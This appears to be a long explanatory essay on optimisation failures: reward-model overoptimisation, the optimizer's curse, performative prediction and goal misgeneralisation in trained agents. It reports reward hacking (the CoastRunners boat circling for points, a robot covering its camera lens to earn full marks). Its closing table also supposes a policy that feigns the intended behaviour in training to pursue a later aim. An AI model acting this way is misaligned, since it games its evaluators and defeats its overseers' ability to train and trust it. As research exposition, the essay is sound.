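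The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well when GPT-4 was used to judge quality. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse. The absence of an evaluator in the code therefore doesn't rule out over-optimisation.

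*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) examines how far a developer can safely strengthen selection at the time of use, when a program generates several answers and a proxy picks one. The paper describes four possible curves for the true score as selection becomes stronger: rising throughout, falling throughout, rising and then falling, or falling and then rising. It presents a theorem that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true score.

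That seems too broad. Suppose one aim in 100,000 opens a trapdoor that removes everything blue, and the robot correctly forecasts a count of zero for it. As the robot compares more aims, the true count first falls to about 2.65, then rises to almost nine as it finds the can. The count falls to zero once the robot compares a million aims and finds the trapdoor. A developer who has seen the score peak cannot assume from the theorem that it will never recover, or that a recovery will last.

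Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. Suppose *M* comparisons went into the proxy. At most 2*M* responses appear in them, and in their simplified model the data carry no information about any other response. The best a program can do is therefore limited by the best of those 2*M* responses. If true scores are normally distributed, the gain can grow only about as fast as √(ln *M*), the same slow growth as in the optimizer's curse. With a KL budget of *K*, the attainable gain is roughly proportional to

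√(min(ln *M*, *K*)).

Under this law, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40 per cent. The law also suggests that *K* should grow with ln *M*, which for best-of-*n* means roughly doubling the number of candidates when the number of comparisons doubles.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-*n* reached. For the smallest proxy, √(ln *M*) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3 per cent for √*M*. But ln *M* explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The gold scores came from a model, and they leave tests with human preferences to later work.

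All these experiments involve text that people can discard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that acts in an environment it knows, but has a flawed evaluator. The paper proves that under certain conditions such an agent does catastrophic harm if it is capable enough, while random or simple behaviour is safe. In its example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get any change accepted, so the grid would go on much as before. An agent needs great skill to reach the extreme outcomes that a flawed evaluator might rate highly.

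The proof assumes that almost all possible outcomes are much worse for the designers than the present, and that the evaluator contains too little information about the designers' preferences to identify the good outcomes. It is hard to check whether a particular system meets these conditions.

### When more search helps, and what to do when it does not

More search lowers the true value when forecasts are accurate, or when their errors are small compared with the differences between actions. If there were no can in the room, the robot's average true count would fall from 2.8 with one aim towards 2 as the number of aims grew, and would not rise again. Some search can also help when the forecast is flawed. In the translation experiment, a beam of ten did better than greedy search, and Gao and colleagues' gold scores rose before they fell.

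If the errors are larger, a programmer can pull each forecast towards a prior estimate, which is what the program would expect before forecasting that particular action. Smith and Winkler recommend this. The formula is the one given earlier for the expected true value, with separate error variances for different actions. Suppose actions like these leave three blue objects on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary shot has a forecast of two and a typical error of 0.5, so its adjusted estimate is 2.2. The can has a forecast of one and a typical error of 3, so its adjusted estimate is 2.8. The robot takes the ordinary shot because it now has the lower estimate.

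Another remedy is to add a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted value. With a penalty equal to the typical error, the ordinary shot scores 2.5 and the can scores 4. Both remedies depend on the program detecting that its forecast for the can is unreliable.

| How the program scores actions | Ordinary shot | Can, if the program puts the error at 3 | Can, if it puts the error at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
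| Forecast alone | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast pulled towards 3 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Forecast plus typical error | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |

In the last column, the can wins under every rule. Ben-Haim makes a similar objection to the Bayesian remedy, asking where the probabilities are supposed to come from. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, mentions hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from the whole set of options. However, this won't reveal a mistake the model is confident about. Developers sometimes train several models and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. But if all the models learned from pictures without paint cans, they may agree and still be wrong.

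Caution can also make the robot reject an unusual action that is good. If the program estimates the typical error for the trapdoor as 3, the trapdoor scores 2.7 under the first remedy and 3 under the second, so the robot takes an ordinary shot and never clears the room.

A programmer can instead limit the search. Five aims would be about right for the robot with the can, but that number depends on how common cans are and how much damage they do, so it may be wrong in another room. A KL penalty like the one in the GPT-2 experiment can have a similar effect. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

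The program can also choose at random among actions that are good enough. Suppose it has 10,000 aims, of which 2,000 hit a blue object and 100 hit the can. An argmin over the full list always hits the can and leaves nine blue objects. If the program instead picks at random from every aim with a forecast of two or less, it hits the can about once in 21 attempts and leaves 2.33 blue objects on average. This beats the search over five aims, without having to identify which forecasts are unreliable. The result depends on the threshold, because at "one or less" only the aims that hit the can would qualify.

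Soft best-of-*n*, which Khalaf and colleagues study, is a gradual version of this. It picks randomly among *n* candidates but gives higher-scoring ones more weight, and a parameter sets how much more. Their method for tuning that parameter requires collecting examples with both proxy and true scores.

Marklund and colleagues also discuss scoring actions directly, for example by how closely they match what a person would do. This makes a program less likely to search for extreme outcomes, but it also loses the main advantage of searching over outcomes, which is that the program may find a method no person knows.

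### Varying the search budget

A programmer can test whether more search raises or lowers the value by changing only the search budget, such as the number of candidates, the depth of lookahead or the number of positions in a tree. For each setting, the programmer runs the program many times and plots the average predicted value of the chosen action and its average true value. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting decision quality against budget before deploying UCT widely.

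More search is helping as long as both lines fall. If the predicted value keeps falling while the true value levels off, the extra search is selecting for prediction errors, as in the optimizer's curse. If the true value rises instead, the program has started to find actions like the paint can. A gap between the lines is not enough to show harm, because the robot's gap is already 0.39 at five aims, where its true count is best.

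Test budgets should increase by a constant factor, as in 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and should go well beyond the one planned for use. At five aims, the robot hits the can in only about one run in 20, so there is a 37 per cent chance that 20 test runs would not reveal the problem. At 500 aims, a single run has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the can and showing the programmer the model's mistake. The run should take place somewhere that nine blue objects do no harm.

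For best-of-*n*, the sweep can take little compute. Aouad and colleagues generated one large pool of responses for each prompt and used subsets of it to calculate the results for all smaller values of *n*. The true value is usually the hardest part to obtain, and it must come from outside the program, as in the test for a reversed sign. If a simulator uses the robot's own world model, it will also predict that one blue object remains after the can bursts, and the two lines will coincide at every budget.

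The plot describes one world model in one set of conditions, so a programmer who retrains the model or moves the robot to another room needs a new plot. If an opponent can choose the situations, the test needs an opponent who is trying to make the program fail. Even the largest budget tested can also be too small to find a rare action. A sweep that stopped at 1,000 aims would almost always miss the trapdoor, and it would just as easily miss a second, worse can that only one aim in 100,000 hit.

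## Working out how the surroundings respond to the program

A program can correctly forecast the result of every action and still end up with more of what it was written to reduce, because people and other systems change what they do once it is running. Suppose the owner of the blue robot's room replaces each blue object the robot destroys with two new ones. The robot sees three blue cells, correctly forecasts that a shot will leave two, and fires. The owner then adds two, making four. The next shot leaves three, and the owner adds two more, making five. After thirteen shots all sixteen cells are blue, whereas there would still be only three if the robot had waited.

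The robot would have waited if its forecast had looked one step further and included the owner's response. But a program that learns its forecasts from data may be unable to learn that response, because data recorded before the robot arrived contain no examples of the owner reacting to it.

### Retraining towards the worst setting

Researchers call a prediction "performative" if using it changes the outcomes it predicts. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a traffic forecast that sends drivers to a recommended road and so fills it. Developers usually cope by repeatedly fitting a model to the latest data, deploying it and collecting new data. This retraining cycle is itself a main loop, and its actions are the settings it could deploy.

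Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which such a loop has the right sign and an exact optimiser, and still drives its loss to the maximum. In its simplest form, the model has one adjustable number, the parameter *θ*, and the data are a single number *z*. The loss is

ℓ(*z*; *θ*) = −*β* · *θ* · *z* + (*γ*/2) · *θ*²,

and deploying *θ* changes the data to *z* = *ε* · *θ*. The constant *β* sets how much the data matter, *γ* how sharply the loss curves, and *ε* how strongly the data respond.

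The true value of a parameter is its loss on the data that it causes, which Miller and colleagues call the performative risk. Putting *εθ* in place of *z* gives

PR(*θ*) = (*γ*/2 − *εβ*) · *θ*².

A stable point is a parameter that has the lowest loss on the data it causes, if those data are held fixed. Retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.

If *γ* and *β* are 1, *ε* is 0.75, and *θ* lies between −1 and 1, the performative risk is −0.25*θ*². The best settings are therefore *θ* = 1 and *θ* = −1, where the risk is −0.25, and the worst is *θ* = 0, where it is 0. Each retraining step treats *z* as fixed and minimises −*θz* + *θ*²/2, which sets *θ* to *z*, or 0.75 times its previous value. Starting from 1, the loop therefore moves *θ* to 0.75, then 0.56, and on towards 0, the only stable point.

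| Retraining | True value before | New parameter | Its predicted value | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.250 | 0.750 | −0.281 | −0.141 |
| 2 | −0.141 | 0.563 | −0.158 | −0.079 |
| 3 | −0.079 | 0.422 | −0.089 | −0.044 |
| 4 | −0.044 | 0.316 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

A bus company could get into this position. Let *θ* be the level of service, with 1 for a full timetable, and *z* the fares per unit of service. The value is running costs, *θ*²/2, minus total fares, *θz*. Frequent buses attract more passengers to each bus, so *z* is 0.75*θ*. With a full timetable, costs are 0.5 and fares 0.75, a surplus of 0.25. The program calculates that cutting a quarter of the service would save 0.219 in costs and lose 0.188 in fares at the present rate, so it makes the cut. Passengers who can no longer rely on the bus then stop using it, and the surplus falls to 0.141. At the new, lower rate of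 fares, another cut looks worthwhile.

*The Decoupled Risk Landscape in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) splits each round into two halves. The program first adjusts the parameter on fixed data, and after deployment the data change in response to the parameter, which stays fixed. In the first round of the bus example, the optimisation lowers the value from −0.250 to −0.281, and the passengers' response raises it to −0.141. The optimiser compares values only within the first half, so every change it makes looks like an improvement.

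### How strong the response has to be

Retraining drives this loss to its maximum when *ε* is between *γ*/(2*β*) and *γ*/*β*, or between 0.5 and 1 in the bus example. The table shows one case below this range, one inside it and one above it, each starting from a parameter of 1.

| *ε* | Where retraining ends | True value there | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
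| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 1 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |

A stronger response does not always mean more harm. If the response is weak, fares never cover costs and the company is right to close the service. If it is strong, the program keeps the full timetable and would return to it from any lower level of service above zero.

Earlier work had proved that retraining converges below this same upper limit, *γ*/*β*. A developer who checks that condition learns that the loop will settle, but in the upper half of the permitted range this example settles on its worst setting.

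### Letting the program forecast its own effect

The repair takes one change to the line that picks the parameter:

```
# retraining loop
deploy(the theta with the lowest loss(latest_data, theta))

# loop that forecasts its own effect
deploy(the theta with the lowest loss(forecast_data(theta), theta))
```

Only the second version uses data that depend on the candidate. If `forecast_data` returns 0.75*θ*, the program computes −0.25*θ*² for each setting and keeps the full timetable.

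Miller and colleagues propose deploying different parameters to estimate how the data respond, then optimising as if the estimate were correct. The bus company could try a full and a half timetable, record fares of 0.75 and 0.375 per unit, and draw a line through them. The estimated slope need not be precise, but it has to be above 0.5. If noise produced an estimate of 0.45, the program would close the service, and with no fares to record, later data would not reveal the mistake.

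With many parameters, the performative risk can also have several local minima even though the loss has only one, and a search may stop at one that isn't the lowest. Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk has only one minimum under certain conditions, and for some kinds of response this holds however strong the response is. One such response occurs when an election forecast discourages people from voting, which shifts the margin in proportion to the model's parameters.

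### What settling is worth

Most research on performative prediction has looked for stable points. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that the people who deploy a model usually want the lowest performative risk, but a stable point is easier to find and certify, and the main methods for finding one need only retraining. Under some conditions, a stable point also has the lowest performative risk.

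They coincide in an example from Hardt, where a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. Suppose the average watch time is 0.1 times the video's quality plus 0.9 times the prediction, all measured in minutes. For a video of quality 10, repeatedly updating the prediction to match the resulting average moves it from 0 to 1, 1.9 and 2.71, and eventually towards 10. At 10 the prediction equals the average outcome, so the squared error is also at its minimum, provided the scatter around the average stays the same.

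Hardt proves that retraining finds such a "stable signal", a part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, even when the model's own influence is much larger. If the prediction had a weight of 2 instead of 0.9, plain retraining would make the predictions grow without limit. A penalty on large predictions stops this by dividing each update by 1 + *δ*, where *δ* is the size of the penalty. With *δ* at 4, each prediction settles at a thirtieth of the video's quality. These predictions are far too small, but they put the videos in the right order, so they are good enough for ranking.

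The bus example has no such signal, because fares there depend only on the service, so a penalty can do harm. With *ε* at 1.25, retraining ends at the best setting, but adding a penalty with *δ* at 0.5 multiplies the parameter by 0.83 each round and takes it to zero, the worst setting. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that extra regularisation (adding such penalties) may eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

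Their main result limits what a reader can work out in advance. They use a number *ρ* to measure the response relative to the curvature of the loss. In the bus example, *ρ* is *εβ*/*γ*. Retraining converges if *ρ* is below 1. Once *ρ* is slightly above 1, finding even an approximate stable point is as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a problem for which no efficient method is known. This is true even when the loss is like the bus company's and the response follows a straight-line formula. The result describes the worst case for systems with many parameters, and a system with a single parameter is easy to work out by hand. But someone could have the complete code of a retraining loop and the exact formula for the response, and still be unable to say where the loop can settle.

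Some loops have no stable point. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall a case in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. If the program retrains on the latest outcome, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Each time, it forecasts a squared error of 0 and gets an error of 1, the largest possible. If it retrains on the average of all past outcomes instead, its predictions go 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and approach one half, where the error is 0.25, the smallest possible.

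Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this for any "no-regret" algorithm, which is one whose average loss approaches that of the best single setting in hindsight. A random mixture of the models it produces is approximately stable however the surroundings respond, and it becomes more stable with each round. The mixture need not have a low performative risk, though. If the bus program averaged all its past data, its service would be at 0.45 after ten retrainings instead of 0.06, but it would still fall towards zero.

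The size of each update matters too. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues trace several algorithms through an example whose loss is *θz*. In a simplified version, the data average 0.5 + *θ*, so the true value is lowest at *θ* = −0.25, where it is −0.0625. The stable point is at *θ* = −0.5, where the true value is 0. A program that starts at 0 and takes small steps passes the best setting on its way to the stable point and loses everything it had gained. A program that optimises fully in each round does worse, because it never settles and keeps jumping between −1 and 1, where the true values are 0.5 and 1.5.

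### Correcting an old reading

The value can also rise because the program's information is out of date. Suppose a program heats or cools a room to hold it at 20°C, and each temperature reading takes two steps to arrive. Let *x*<sub>t</sub> be the number of degrees by which the room is too warm at step *t*. The value is the size of this error, and the program always corrects by the full amount of the latest reading:

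*x*<sub>t+1</sub> = *x*<sub>t</sub> − *x*<sub>t−2</sub>.

If the room is one degree too warm for the first three steps, the errors are

1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 3, 0, −4, −7.

The program forecasts an error of zero at every step. Its first correction is exactly right, but the next two readings were taken before it and still show the room one degree too warm, so the program cools the room twice more.

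To find the rate of growth, let the program correct by a fraction *k* of the reading, and look for solutions in which each step multiplies the error by a fixed number *λ*. Such a number must satisfy

*λ*³ − *λ*² + *k* = 0.

When *k* is 1, one solution is −0.755 and the other two are a pair of complex numbers, which represent a swing. At each step, the swing grows by a factor equal to the size of those numbers. The three solutions multiply to −*k*, so the square of this factor is 1/0.755, or 1.325, and the factor is 1.15. The swing therefore grows by about 15 per cent a step and repeats about every nine steps.

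The swing neither grows nor shrinks when the factor is 1. The remaining solution must then be −*k*, and substituting that into the equation gives *k*² + *k* = 1, or *k* = 0.618. For any smaller positive *k*, the room settles. At *k* = 0.3, for example, the error swings to −0.26, then back to 0.06, and keeps shrinking. If *k* is below about 0.148, the room never overshoots.

For a delay of *d* steps, the limit on *k* is 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)). This is 1 for a delay of one step, 0.28 for five and 0.15 for ten. A programmer who knows the delay can therefore check the size of the correction without running the program.

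The program could also record its recent corrections and add to each reading the corrections it has made since the sensor took that reading. The sum is the present temperature, apart from any disturbance in the last two steps, so the program can safely make the full correction. As with the bus timetable, the program does better when its forecast includes the effect of its own actions.

### When others predict the program

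Sometimes the surroundings respond before the program acts. Suppose a child likes to watch the laser and reads the blue robot's code each morning. The child puts out six balls if the code will make the robot fire at a blue ball, and only one if it will make the robot wait. The robot has one turn, and a shot removes one ball.

| What the child expects | Balls put out | Left if the robot fires | Left if the robot waits |
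|---|---|---|---|
| Firing | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Waiting | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Whatever the child has put out, firing leaves one ball fewer than waiting. The searching program predicts this correctly, so it fires, and the day ends with five balls remaining. A program that always waited would have left one.

The table has the structure of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave a second box with a smaller, visible prize. The contents are fixed by the time the player chooses, so taking both boxes always gets the player more than taking the closed box alone, but players who take both find the closed box empty.

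Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study learning programs in such situations. They consider value-based learners, which estimate the reward for each action and come to choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the learner takes only the closed box with probability *p*. Taking only that box then gives an average reward of 10*p*, and taking both gives 10*p* + 5. Because taking both gives 5 more whatever the value of *p*, the learner can settle only on taking both, which means *p* = 0. But the average reward of the whole policy is 5 + 5*p*, so this is the policy with the lowest reward.

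A policy is "ratifiable" if every action it uses has the highest expected reward, given that the surroundings are responding to that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that whenever a value-based learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, that policy is ratifiable. In a variant of another puzzle, where Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will be in, the only ratifiable policy is also the best, and learners reliably reached it if they reduced their random exploration slowly enough. In other cases a learner cannot settle on any policy.

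The paper's practical example is a self-driving car that a company could set to choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers would not know which style it was using, so they would treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving would probably perform better. Once careful cars are common, however, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The trial correctly measured the effect of a day's driving, but not the effect of adopting careful driving as a policy, because other drivers had not yet adapted to it.

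Others may also be responding to something different from the program itself. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues describe a bank whose website lets applicants try out one credit model while the bank uses another to decide on loans. Someone forecasting the applicants' behaviour needs the model on the website.

### Whether minimising is to blame

One reply is that these failures come from a bad description of the situation rather than from minimising. The bus program treated its passengers as fixed, and the heating program treated an old temperature as the current one. A program that had the exact performative risk for every setting and chose the lowest could not end at the highest, unless all the settings were equally good.

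This is correct for the buses and the heating, but it fits the child and the balls less well. In that case, every forecast the robot made was accurate, and it went wrong because it ranked actions after the child had already responded to its code. To do better, someone would have to rank whole programs before the child read them. One can also call that a better description of the situation, but then the reply amounts to the claim that a different loop would have done better.

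The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar distinction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory about what to aim for indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve its aims achieve them less well as a result. In one of his examples, an armed robber threatens a man's family to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, because threats are useless against someone who does not respond to them. Such a theory may tell people to become people who do not always act on it, and Parfit did not conclude that its aims are wrong. In the same way, `count_blue` can stay as it is in the child's room. If the designers used it to score complete programs, they would choose one that waits.

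Giving the program a better description also causes a problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which a forecaster announces a probability *p* that an event will happen. The announcement changes the actual probability to *p* + 0.01 if *p* is at most one half, and to *p* − 0.01 if it is higher. Announcing one half gives a squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible. Announcing 0 or 1 gives 0.01, because the event then almost never or almost always happens. A program that accounts for its own effect will therefore announce 0 or 1 and bring about the outcome it forecasts, even if its designers only wanted it to describe the world.

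### Signs in logs and simulations

When a search exploits errors in a static world model, the gap between predicted and true value tends to widen. In the bus example, the gap narrows from 0.141 after the first retraining to 0.025 after the fourth, while the true value gets worse. At zero service, the forecasts are perfect. A log therefore needs to include the true value over many rounds, starting before the first retraining.

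Accurate forecasts prove little for another reason. Perdomo considers a forecaster that picks at random between announcing a probability of one half and announcing very slightly more. On average, the event happens as often as announced, and the forecasts pass any test that treats almost identical announcements alike, even though their error is the largest possible.

The changes from one retraining to the next show how strongly the surroundings respond. The bus parameter falls by 0.25, then 0.188, then 0.141, so each change is 0.75 times the one before. Hardt shows that in his model, three successive versions are enough to calculate the strength of the response, even if the loop has not settled, but that the calculation fails if the surroundings are also changing for other reasons. A ratio between −1 and 1 means that the loop is settling, and a negative ratio means that it overshoots each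 time. Whether the loop is settling on a good setting depends on the loss as well as the ratio. For a loss of the bus company's form, a ratio between 0.5 and 1 means that the loop is settling on the worst setting, whereas for the video platform, a ratio of 0.9 led to the best one.

Delay leaves a different pattern, in which the error changes sign at regular intervals and each peak is higher than the last. A programmer can confirm the cause in a simulator by making the correction smaller. With a two-step delay, the swings should die out once the correction falls below 0.618 of the reading.

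A simulator that replays recorded data cannot show any of these responses. It would score the first cut in bus services at −0.281, as the program did. The simulated passengers have to react. How strongly real passengers would react may be unknown, so the programmer can repeat the run with *ε* from 0 to well above 1 and plot the true value at the end of each run. If other people will be able to study the program, the simulated people need access to its policy too.

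In the field, the company could keep the full timetable in one town while the program retrains in another. After four retrainings, the surplus would be 0.250 in the first town and 0.025 in the second. Alternating the two timetables daily in one town would miss most of this difference, because passengers decide whether to rely on a bus based on how it runs over months.

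## Predicting a loop whose decisions come from a trained network

The functions in the blue robot's program are short enough to read. In many current AI systems, the function that picks the action is a neural network, a large set of numbers called weights that a training process has adjusted over many rounds. A reader can print every weight and still not know what the network will do. The code around the network is easy to read, but a reader learns much less from it than from the robot's loop.

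### Two loops without an argmin

Here are the two loops that usually surround a network. One produces it and the other runs it.

```
# training loop
repeat:
    room    = next_training_room()
    actions = play(network, room)
    r       = reward(room, actions)
    network = adjust(network, actions, r)
save(network)

# agent loop
history = [instructions]
repeat:
    reply   = model(history)
    result  = execute(reply)
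    history = history + [reply, result]
```

The training loop puts a network in a series of rooms, lets it act and scores the outcome. `adjust` then changes the network's weights to make actions that earned a high reward more likely. For the blue robot, `reward` could return 1 for each blue cell removed. When training ends, the developers save the network, and its weights usually stay fixed.

The agent loop runs a language-model agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a command line or, in this case, a laser. On each pass, the program sends the model a text history of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with a command, and the program executes it and adds the result to the history.

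The training loop optimises the network's weights, and it scores an action only after the network has taken it. The agent loop contains no score. Neither loop forecasts the results of the available actions and picks the one with the lowest predicted value, as the robot's loop did, so a reader has no comparable guarantee about which action the program will choose. A reader of the agent loop can be sure only that the program will try to execute whatever the model writes.

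The designers' objective can influence the agent's behaviour through `reward`, which shapes the weights during training, or through words in `instructions`, such as "leave as few blue cells as possible". Editing `reward` after the network has been saved has no effect. Editing the words changes an input to the network, and how the network responds depends on its training. *Two notions of a goal*, an online essay, separates acquiring aims from choosing actions by when each happens. After a training cut-off, an agent only chooses actions, whereas an agent that keeps learning, as people do, also continues to acquire its aims from feedback.

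The network may still carry out a search itself. A language model can write down several plans in its reasoning, predict where each one leads and pick one, and a network might do something similar inside its weights. But the code does not contain the criterion for ranking those plans. Some programs also run a search around a network, as in AlphaGo and best-of-*n* sampling, and the earlier checks apply to that outer search.

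REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, shows how little of the reward survives in the finished network. After each action *a* in situation *s*, it changes the weights *θ* to

*θ* + *η* · *r* · ∇ log π(*a*|*s*),

where *η* is the step size and the last term is the direction that makes the action more probable. Suppose a tiny network has one weight, set to 0, and fires with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*θ*</sup>), or 50 per cent. It fires, removes a blue cell and earns a reward of 1. The last term is 0.5, so with a step size of 1 the weight rises to 0.5 and the probability of firing rises to 62 per cent. If it had waited and earned nothing, the weight would have stayed at 0. The reward only scales a change to the weight, and the saved network contains no copy of it.

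### A wrong score and a wrong lesson

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a network that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for progress round the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

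Agents trained on the platform game CoinRun pursued the wrong goal even though their reward was correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe the game, in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

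They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skill in the new setting but uses it for something other than the reward. It differs from incompetence, in which the agent gets stuck or moves at random. To make the difference precise, they used Orseau and colleagues' method for telling agents from devices. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked steadily to the goal's old position was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a single route and then got lost.

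A reader of the code could have predicted the boat's behaviour but not the runner's. The boat race's scoring code shows that finishing earns nothing. The reader would also need to know the track layout and how long the targets take to reappear to predict that the boat would circle in the lagoon. Suppose a boat that follows the course collects 2,000 points in 100 seconds, and a boat circling in the lagoon collects 300 points every 12 seconds. Circling then earns 2,500 points in 100 seconds, and a sufficiently thorough training process will probably find it.

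The scoring code of CoinRun has no such fault. However, the function that builds the levels always puts the coin at the right-hand end. A reader could work out from this that "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in every training level, but nothing in the code shows which of them the network will learn. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that exploits a faulty reward scores well on it, while one that has learned the wrong goal scores badly once the setting changes.

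Their other experiments show that the choice is hard to guess. One agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour had influenced it more than shape. In another maze, agents earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

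The blue robot could learn a wrong goal in the same way. Suppose every training room contains three blue balls and nothing else that is blue or round. A policy that shoots blue things and a policy that shoots balls would both clear every room. If 2 per cent of the rooms instead contained three blue cubes and a few red balls, the ball-shooting policy would leave an average of 0.06 blue objects per room, and the blue-shooting policy would leave none. The difference would be easy to miss on a graph of training progress, but `adjust` could use it to favour one policy over the other.

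In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. But in the maze with cheese in a corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in a fairly large region. The number of varied examples a network needs therefore seems to depend on the task.

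Even a network's own estimates of reward can mislead a reader about what the program will do. The CoinRun agents were trained with a "critic", a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had learned to use the wall as a stand-in for the coin. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An agent that followed the critic would have stayed at the wall or returned to it, but this one passed through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Its policy had learned to move right as a stand-in for following the critic's estimates.

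### What training leaves behind

Although `adjust` raises reward, the finished network may not pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner says he does not expect reinforcement learning to produce agents that primarily value reward. Such an agent, which he calls a "reward optimizer", gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing it without reward. If the task is eating pizza, it would take the reward and leave the pizza. Turner argues that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and those may concern pizza, coins or the right-hand side of the screen.

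The arithmetic of REINFORCE supports part of this. Suppose covering the camera would earn the blue robot far more than any shot, but the untrained network covers it only once in a million passes. The network then has a 1 per cent chance of covering the camera at least once in 10,000 passes of training. If it never does, `adjust` cannot reinforce that action, and the network goes on shooting. The camera loop discussed earlier, which searched over forecasts, covered its lens on the first pass because it compared every action on the list, including those it had never tried.

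Turner limits his claim to methods of this type, including REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites a reply by the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Specifying which program is running resolves some of the disagreement. If a program learns to predict reward and then searches for the actions with the highest prediction, reward is clearly its target, and it would tend to use the delusion box. The code shows whether the deployed program contains such a search. If the program contains only a network that maps inputs to actions, the code doesn't settle whether reward is its target.

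In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a broader account called the behavioral selection model. It treats training as a selection process, in which a motive or habit becomes more influential in the network if it causes behaviour that training rewards. An aim of getting reward meets this condition, as does any other aim that produces the same behaviour in training.

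The table applies this to a blue robot controlled by a trained network. In the third column, the scorer judges from the camera picture, so the robot gets full marks if the lens is covered. In the last column, nobody is scoring, and the room contains the hologram and its projector.

| What guides the policy | Ordinary training room | Room where a covered lens earns full marks | Unscored room with a hologram |
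|---|---|---|---|
| Removing blue from the room | Shoots blue objects | Shoots blue objects | Shoots the projector |
| Getting a high score | Shoots blue objects | Covers the lens | Unclear |
| A later aim, for which it must first pass training | Shoots blue objects | Covers the lens | Pursues the later aim |
| A habit of firing at blue patches | Shoots blue objects | Shoots blue objects | Fires at the hologram |

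Training only in ordinary rooms cannot distinguish the four policies, however long it runs. If speed counts and the training includes rooms where a covered lens earns full marks, it favours covering the lens and works against the motive the designers intended.

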